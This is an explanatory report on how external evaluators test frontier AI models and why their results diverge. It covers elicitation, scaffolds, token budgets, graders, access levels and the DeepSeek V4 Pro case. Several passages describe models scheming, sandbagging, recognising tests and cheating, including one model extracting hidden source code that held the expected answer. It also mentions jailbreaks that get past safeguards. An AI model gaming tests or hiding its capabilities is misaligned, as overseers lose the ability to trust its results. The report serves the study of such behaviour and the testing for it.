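# External evaluation of frontier AI models: inconsistent methods and how regulators can build common ones

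## External evaluators of AI models and their work

In an external evaluation, an organisation tests an AI model built by another company. The practice has developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Evaluators try to find out whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether its safeguards work, and whether it behaves as its developer intends.

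Developers test their own models too, often with far more staff and computing power than any outsider has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not enough, because a developer cannot foresee every risk in its own systems, and the company that judges whether a model is safe also profits from releasing it early. Outsiders cannot judge a model's safety just by reading what companies publish, since much of the relevant detail is confidential, some of it for good reason.

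Governments have started to rely on these tests. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers that sign it commit, with some exceptions, to bringing in external evaluators. The science behind the tests is less settled than this reliance suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review that the state's governor requested, named third-party evaluation as a key instrument of transparency but also noted "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

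### From request to report

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is the best place to start for a step-by-step account of the work. For example, a developer about to release a model might agree to let the institute test whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

Evaluators do much of their work before they receive the model. They begin with a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm, including who the attacker is, what they already know and where they would need help. If the concern is an amateur attacker, the test prompts should read as though an amateur wrote them. From the risk model, the team builds tasks, decides how to score them and collects baseline scores from human testers or other models. It then writes down the plan, drafts as much of the report as it can,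 including the form of the headline claims, and has both reviewed. The institute compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a method before seeing the data. The team leaves only the final prompts and settings open, because it has to tune them to the model.

The evaluator and developer also have to agree on scope, access and the right to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, they almost always do so in a one-off confidential contract. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that evaluators sometimes get days instead of weeks.

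Once the developer gives them access, evaluators begin elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. They vary the prompts, adjust settings and put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. They tune this setup on one set of tasks and test the model on another, because tuning on the test tasks would overstate the model's ability.

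The institute planned its tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying improvement over earlier models, the team spends another week or two on manual work, such as bespoke elicitation and a close reading of individual successes and failures. A large jump in capability, or a troubling finding at that stage, leads to several weeks of work with outside experts. In 2024 this plan was still an ideal. The institute did not know how far a reassuring result from the quick tests could replace the slower ones, which matters because the slower tests are run only if the quick ones raise concern.

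Evaluators report their findings to the developer, preferably while there is still time to change the safeguards. The public may later see a summary in the system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. However, Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms.

External evaluators have often tested finished models shortly before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Some developers, however, have recently begun to give them employee-like access to systems and staff, an arrangement called embedded evaluation.

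### The kinds of test

Some tests ask what a model could do and others what it would do.

The cheapest way to measure a model's ability is a set of questions with automatic scoring. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute examined five publicly available models for, among other things, expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. A second language model grades the answers to open-ended questions of this sort against a rubric written by experts, and the evaluators calibrate that grader against human scores. Question sets test many topics quickly but are weaker evidence of danger, and the institute advised against making strong claims from automated tests alone. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes in its report on third-party assessments that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to create a bioweapon or only general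 knowledge of microbiology.

In agent tasks, evaluators give the model a scaffold and a goal that takes many steps to reach. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the flag or does not. Evaluators can also award partial credit for milestones to see how close a failing model came. The Forum tells reviewers to ask whether such exercises measure the skills of a real attacker or a talent for puzzles.

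In safeguard tests, evaluators try to get past the protections that a developer has built around a model. They may write a "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks the model into answering a request it should refuse, wear down its refusals over a long conversation, or name a dangerous compound in an unusual notation. Much of this work is red teaming, in which experts probe a model by hand as an adversary would. Success depends heavily on the tester's skill, and although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one does not rule out weaknesses that the team missed.

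Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is concerned with scheming, which it defines as "AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals". For example, a model might notice a test and deliberately do badly on it. An evaluator might look for this by setting the same problems twice, once with a note that high scores will lead to new restrictions on the model, and comparing the scores. But a model that recognises tests may also recognise this one. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them.

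Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Evaluators compare a group that uses the model with one that uses ordinary tools such as internet search. The task has to be a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. These studies are slow and need careful design, so no evaluator can run them for every risk. The institute mainly used them to show what level of ability should cause concern, which tests that take less time and effort can then track.

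### Validity and reproducibility

Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Under the Code's definition, a result has internal validity when it is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws of method that could undermine it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) gives examples of evaluations that fall short. Rephrasing the questions or changing the structure of a test can shift the scores substantially, so a score may reflect the wording as much as the model. Even with the wording fixed, a researcher who ran GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, ten times got noisy results. Evaluators can address these problems as other experimental scientists do, with enough questions, repeated runs and proper statistics. They also need a remedy specific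 to AI, which is evidence that the test questions did not leak into the model's training data.

External validity is the extent to which a test result reflects a model's behaviour outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. Paskov and colleagues object that the test ignored users who remove the safeguards, which they can do cheaply through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Meta's measurement may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to the danger because a determined attacker would not use the model in the form that Meta tested.

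An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same data, code, techniques and conditions. A developer can show this, for example, by having an independent party successfully repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the test data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

None of these qualities guarantees that two evaluators will agree. A flawed test can be entirely reproducible. A bigger problem for a regulator is that two evaluators can each run a sound and repeatable test of the same model and report different results, because they chose different tasks or gave the model different tools. Paskov and colleagues had also proposed portability, which is how easily different institutions can run the same evaluation on their own equipment. The Code's list omits portability, as does RAND's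 *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which compiles good practice from test design to documentation.

### Who the evaluators are

Most private evaluators have a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, uses its own suites of tasks to measure how well models work on their own, particularly at AI research. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and scheming. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Irregular, a security company, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues also list FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test safeguards, and Transluce, which emphasises testing a model's internals as well as its answers.

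Government institutes cover a wider range of topics. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous systems, safeguards, and effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. It can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrates on national security risks. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

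External evaluators are small organisations, and a regulator who wants a second opinion on a risk such as scheming has very few to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated from public information in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI employed "only a few hundred" people full-time. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and CAISI had substantially less. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

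Larger commercial firms may relieve the shortage. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. It is unclear whether these newcomers will make evaluation methods more consistent. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations fail to measure how much a model's responses to prompts vary. His firm sells a competing service, but the gap he describes is real and concerns internal validity.

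### What an outside assessment is for

Developers bring in evaluators for different reasons, and the Frontier Model Forum sorts these into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, review whether those tests measure what they should, or examine whether the results support the claim that the model is safe. Reruns tend to expose small but important faults, such as coding errors or a sensitivity to wording that the original team had not explored. They are also expensive, and sometimes impossible where the method depends on company secrets.

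In a robustness assessment, the evaluator chooses a different method to examine the same safety claim. The Forum's examples are METR's task suites, Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming, and adversarial attacks on safeguards. Supplementation is closer to consultancy. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer then uses internally.

The purpose of an external evaluation affects what a disagreement with the developer's result means. If a rerun produces a clearly different number that chance variation cannot explain, someone has made a mistake or failed to record a test condition. If a robustness assessment produces a different number, both teams may be right, since they measured in different ways. A regulator who sees only the two numbers cannot tell which case applies.

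### How immature the field is

Nearly everyone who writes about external evaluation calls it immature or nascent. Brundage and colleagues made this judgment more precise by comparing practice in January 2026 on nine dimensions with the auditing regime they would like to see.

| Dimension | Practice in January 2026 | Mature regime |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; detail depends on the contract | Standard public reports, with reasons for anything withheld |
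| Access | Mostly what the public gets, with a few deeper pilots | Comparable to that of a trusted internal engineer |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | Emerging norms and one-off contracts | Clear professional norms with incentives behind them |
| Continuous monitoring | Single snapshots with an unknown shelf life | Constant checks; findings lose force as the model changes |
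| Scope | Mainly the capabilities of the model | The whole company, including security and governance |
| Scale | A few developers, voluntarily | Every frontier developer |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill | Access and funding are safe whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the ecosystem | A few specialised private evaluators and government agencies | Specialists and generalists who work out best practice together |

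The rows on rigour and standardisation matter most for comparing results. Evaluators start from different threat models, use different scoring rubrics, and may disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. Often nobody has written down the criteria for a model to pass or fail. Short assessments make this worse. They rarely last more than a few weeks, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months.

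The comparison is partly a judgement by interested parties. Several of its many authors work for evaluators or for organisations that promote auditing, and they relied on their own experience where they found no published evidence. But the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies being tested, agrees on the central point, reporting that the lack of technical standards leads to inconsistent research designs and makes results difficult to compare.

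Access has improved since January. Anthropic has started to give a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of what its chief executive had promised. Having more evaluators with deeper access will probably lead to more disagreements, and the evaluators seem to expect this. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks developers to take on several evaluation organisations at once and to let them share where their conclusions differ.

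## Why evaluators get different results from the same model

Every test of an AI model follows an evaluation protocol, the full set of choices about tasks, prompts, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring. Two evaluators can make most of these choices differently and still report scores on the same benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). The effect of a single choice on the score ranges from almost nothing to more than the gap between two leading models.

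### What the evaluator wants to know

Evaluators with different purposes should get different results from the same model. A bank that wants a model to answer customers' questions needs to know how it typically performs with an ordinary prompt, the safeguards on and one answer per question. A government agency worried about cyberattacks needs to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, so its test needs a good scaffold, a large budget and many attempts.

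The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way when they compare models. How strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on their aim, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. The choice of scaffold also depends on the aim, according to Epoch AI, a research group that benchmarks many companies' models. One standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to find the limit of a model's ability.

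Published scores contain both legitimate differences and errors. An error is a difference the evaluator did not intend, such as a server crash recorded as a wrong answer.

### Tasks and wording

Evaluators who want to measure the same ability may choose different tasks. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) switched to a new task suite and new testing software, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. This is only mildly reassuring, since the same organisation produced both sets of estimates.

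The tasks may be faulty. The instructions may demand too much detail, the automatic checks may be too vague, or a task may break when outside software changes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which models work through a computer's command line, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). Two evaluators using the old and new versions could therefore rank models similarly but report very different scores, which is a problem for anyone who compares a score with a fixed threshold.

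Other well-known benchmarks also contain errors. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page gives a rate of 5 to 10% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects that a model has to fix.

The wording of the prompt matters less than it used to, at least for simple question sets. Epoch AI looked at four popular software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test. Each worded its instructions differently, and the default temperature, which controls how random the answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch then varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch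 saw as much variation even when it kept the same implementation.

### Scaffold and tools

The scaffold can change how a model approaches an agent task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined this on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code, 41% of its answers came from text printed by the paper's unmodified code and 3% from viewing an image of a figure. When the same model ran in another scaffold, CORE-Agent, 21% came from printed text and 31% from images. The model also scored lower in CORE-Agent, largely because fallback methods such as reading images failed.

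The cleanest way to measure how a scaffold affects scores is to change only the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) came close to this, with hypotheses registered in advance. It tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files, with three attempts at each task. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another made the model write a full plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

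On the harder tasks, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 points, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points, and 4 on the easier tasks. These results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The ReAct scaffold came with a web browser while the others had a search tool, so part of its disadvantage may come from this difference in tools.

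Leaderboards, where many teams submit their own results, show a similar spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a single model's scores on the SWE-bench leaderboard had a median range of 15.6 points across different scaffolds. When a team later resubmitted the same scaffold and model, the median range was 5.4 points. That smaller range includes more than chance variation, because teams sometimes change a scaffold between submissions without renaming it.

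According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), how consistently models rank across scaffolds depends on the benchmark. The reliability of rankings across scaffolds was 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

There is also good evidence that the choice of scaffold does not always affect results much. METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were lowering models' measured performance. It compared them with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and with OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5, and found no statistically significant difference in either model's time horizon. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the estimate.

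These findings can be reconciled if scores drop mainly when the scaffold is minimal or suits the model badly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified as 52.8% in a minimal scaffold, 63.2% in a fuller one with extra tools, and 63.7% in the vendor's own. The two more developed scaffolds produced nearly the same score. On *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in its vendor's scaffold and zero in a neutral one, while Kimi-K2.6 fell from 16.7% to 3.7%. These are only two models, but an evaluator using only the neutral scaffold would have reported that Qwen3.7-Max could not do the tasks.

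### Tokens and time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens cost money, so evaluators limit how many a model may use on each task. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was close to a solution.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much raising these limits improves models' performance. The team, mostly from the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same scaffold. Each model attempted every task in five separate runs, with and without feedback on whether its answers were correct. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the top of evaluators' typical range to a much higher level.

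| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

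The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Budget still matters on the two software benchmarks, where gains were small because most of the improvement came before the upper end of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within its small usual budget.

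In cybersecurity, the token budget directly affects judgements of how dangerous a model is. Models solved around 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

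Newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small token budget also understates progress. Across the past year's models, AISI's estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Small budgets are still useful because they show what someone with little money could do with the model. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score.

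### The number of attempts

The same model can get different scores depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows at each task. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 20%. If the evaluator allows k attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8^k, which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten.

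This calculation assumes that every task is equally difficult and that attempts are independent, meaning that failing one attempt does not make failing the next more likely. Real tasks often break both assumptions. Repeated attempts help most when success depends partly on chance. A model that always solves ten tasks out of 50 and never solves the other 40 scores 20% whether it gets one attempt or ten.

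Evaluators who follow identical protocols can also get different scores by luck. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and gets one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 50, or about 5.7 points. Two evaluators who each run this test once will get scores ten or more points apart about a quarter of the time. Averaging five attempts at each task keeps the expected score at 20% but reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points. Counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds instead measures something different and gives a much higher score.

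Experiments show that scores vary both between identical runs and between scaffolds. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Small tests are noisier. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a change of scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks. Some of that change may be chance, since another model moved from 73% to 87% when a test was repeated with identical settings.

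McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model's score rose when it could submit more than one answer to the same task and only its best answer counted. The gain ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and 9.3 without that feedback.

Whether to count a model's best attempt depends on the use the evaluator has in mind. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and keep trying until it does, so the best of ten attempts is a reasonable measure of the threat, but a patient asking for medical advice cannot pick the correct answer out of ten. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and counting only their first or last submission lowered the scores.

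### Graders, refusals and failed runs

Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. All three figures come from the same runs, so changing the scoring rule raised the result more than twentyfold. METR did not consider any of the three robust. The confidence interval for the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks.

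Automatic graders also make simpler mistakes. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault when it read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial tools had done surprisingly badly. Epoch AI warns that when a second language model does the grading, the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on results.

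Evaluators can also get different results because they treat refusals differently. A model that refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80 scores 40% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are left out. Without its safeguards, the model might score anywhere from 40% to 60%, assuming its performance on the other tasks stays the same. Counting refusals as failures may suit a test of the product people use, but the score is a poor measure of what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Evaluators can test a version without safeguards only if the developer grants them enough access.

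Few published studies seem to measure how much the treatment of refusals changes frontier models' scores. It could matter, since Terminal-Bench reports that refusals and answers that exceed the length limit make up most of the remaining errors in version 4.0. Starace's study suggests how much the treatment of unfinished runs can change scores. A software fault had broken many of the runs in which Anthropic's models used the two more structured scaffolds. Counting every broken run as a wrong answer narrowed the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds on the harder tasks from 28 points to 14. On the easier tasks, the same rule widened the gap from 3 points to 13.

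### The computing environment

Agent tests run on real computers, which can fail or run out of memory. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard and traced the difference to memory limits. Its system shut down a task as soon as the task exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief peaks.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the same Claude model's scores on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and any change in score could be due to chance. Beyond that, more resources made the test easier. For example, some models begin a statistics task by installing a large set of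 standard software, which crashes without plenty of memory. A model that writes a short program from scratch can succeed with or without the extra memory.

The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and fewer runs timed out or failed.

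Evaluators often access a model through an outside provider that runs it on its own servers. When Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers, every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when traffic was high. One never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings performed the same. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Most of these problems are errors rather than legitimate choices, and they affect new models most, at the time when people most want independent results.

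### Leaked test items

If a model's training data included the test questions, its score partly measures memory. Agents with internet access can also find the answers during the test, and a scaffold can supply them by accident. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes earlier work that found that one official scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave the model worked examples overlapping with the test set. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same questions would get different scores if only one used that scaffold.

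Evaluators can guard against leaks by keeping some tasks private. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on public and private benchmarks. It scored 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points below it on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not published. CAISI's figures cannot show whether the gap is wider on PortBench because the public tasks leaked or because DeepSeek trails Claude by more at rewriting programs in another language, which PortBench tests, than at fixing existing ones, which SWE-bench tests.

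Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

### Two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation is one of the clearest published cases of two organisations reporting different results for the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reports a score of 80.6% and CAISI reports 74%.

CAISI's report rules out some explanations for the gap. CAISI ran the model on hardware it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task). It then reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. Chance could account for part of the gap, since single runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points.

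The remaining possible causes are the scaffold and the token budget. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI used a plain ReAct agent and allowed 500,000 weighted tokens, half of what it allowed on PortBench. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". This explanation is plausible but untested. CAISI did not report what happens when it changes these factors one at a time, so readers can't tell from its report how many points each factor accounts for.

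The two organisations disagreed more seriously about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind American models. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. They disagreed mainly because they chose different tasks. On the science and mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's suite, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It fell well behind on PortBench, on a set of cybersecurity challenges and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's report included none of these three tests.

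CAISI combined the results with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every AI model. It gave equal weight to five subject areas, so the only abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as three mathematics tests together. Different weights could have produced a shorter lag. As an American agency comparing Chinese and American models, CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results and used the same scaffold and budget for every model. Its figures are the better evidence for comparing models, though DeepSeek's higher SWE-bench score may be closer to what the model can do in a good scaffold.

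OpenAI and Epoch AI had a similar disagreement in 2025. According to a press report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch scored OpenAI's o3 at around 10% on FrontierMath, well below OpenAI's highest claimed score. OpenAI's earlier announcement had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Epoch had also used a newer release of the benchmark.

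### Scores that companies report about themselves

Companies' own scores are hard to compare because companies change their methods from one release to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and switched off extended reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five. OpenAI used 477 tasks for several models because it had technical difficulties with the rest, and it averaged four trials for o3-mini. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3.

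Some of these differences matter little. Averaging more trials, for example, makes a score more precise without raising it. The missing tasks could matter more. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score between 76% and 81% on the full set, depending on its results on the other 23. That is enough to change the order of leading models when they are only a few points apart. The changes to tools and reasoning could have a larger effect, and readers who see only the headline number can't correct for them.

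Differences between evaluators' results do not show that companies inflate their own. When Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA scores with its own runs, most agreed closely. But GPQA is a short set of multiple-choice questions with few settings to vary. Disagreements are larger in agent tasks, where evaluators have far more choices to make about the scaffold and budget.

One remedy would be for outside organisations to run the benchmarks that companies advertise, using the same method for every model. Companies would submit a model at least a week before release, and the evaluator would commit to publishing the results on release day. But developers train their models to work with particular tools, so a uniform set-up may favour some models over others. An evaluator could address this by running each model in both the common set-up and the company's own, and publishing both scores.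 It would be harder to check that the submitted model is the same one the company later releases to the public.

A common method would also have to change as models improve. Euro NCAP, the European programme that has crash-tested new cars since 1997, revises its tests regularly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

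## How access shapes what an evaluator can find

An evaluator chooses its own prompts, scaffold and budget, but the developer decides how much of the model and the company the evaluator can see. Someone testing a public chatbot can show that it answers a dangerous question, but can't tell what the model could do without its safeguards, or whether the company would notice the model misbehaving while doing the company's own work.

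### Five levels of access

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface by sending prompts and reading the answers. This needs no agreement with the developer and can prove that a product has a certain flaw, such as a working jailbreak. If the product refuses or fails, the evaluator learns little about the underlying model, because a filter may have blocked the answer. The test also comes after release, when the public is already exposed to any problem it reveals.

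An evaluator who tests a pre-release version can report problems while the developer still has time to fix them. Developers usually provide this version through an API, a connection that lets the evaluator's software send prompts to the developer's servers. Apollo Research sees three limits in testing only the final version. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. The model may also detect that it is being tested.

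To estimate the most a model could do for an attacker, evaluators need a version that the developer has trained or configured not to refuse. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for putting an upper bound on a system's risks, since they show the worst case if the safeguards fail. A low score on this version is much better evidence that the model lacks a capability than a low score on the public version, although weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance could still explain the low score. Evaluators have to test the safeguards separately, on the version people will use.

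Access to a model's internals helps evaluators detect deliberate underperformance. Some evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or can fine-tune it. Full "white-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An evaluator with this access can alter the model's internal activity, for example to weaken its recognition that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

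Saved versions of a model from earlier in training can reveal problems that are not visible in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, cites measurements of OpenAI's o3. During one stage of training, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming can also increase during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning, so a test of the final version could miss them.

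Even complete access to a model doesn't show an evaluator how the company uses it. Frontier developers have AI agents write code, run experiments and help train other models, and they use monitoring software to watch those agents for harmful behaviour. An evaluator checking whether the monitoring works needs employee-like access to the live systems, the staff who run them and records such as incident logs. The evaluator can then compare the company's written policies with what people do. But staff may censor themselves in front of an outsider or move a sensitive discussion elsewhere, and employee-like access doesn't reveal what a company hides from its own employees.

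### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues link access to confidence through a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion, favorable or not, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
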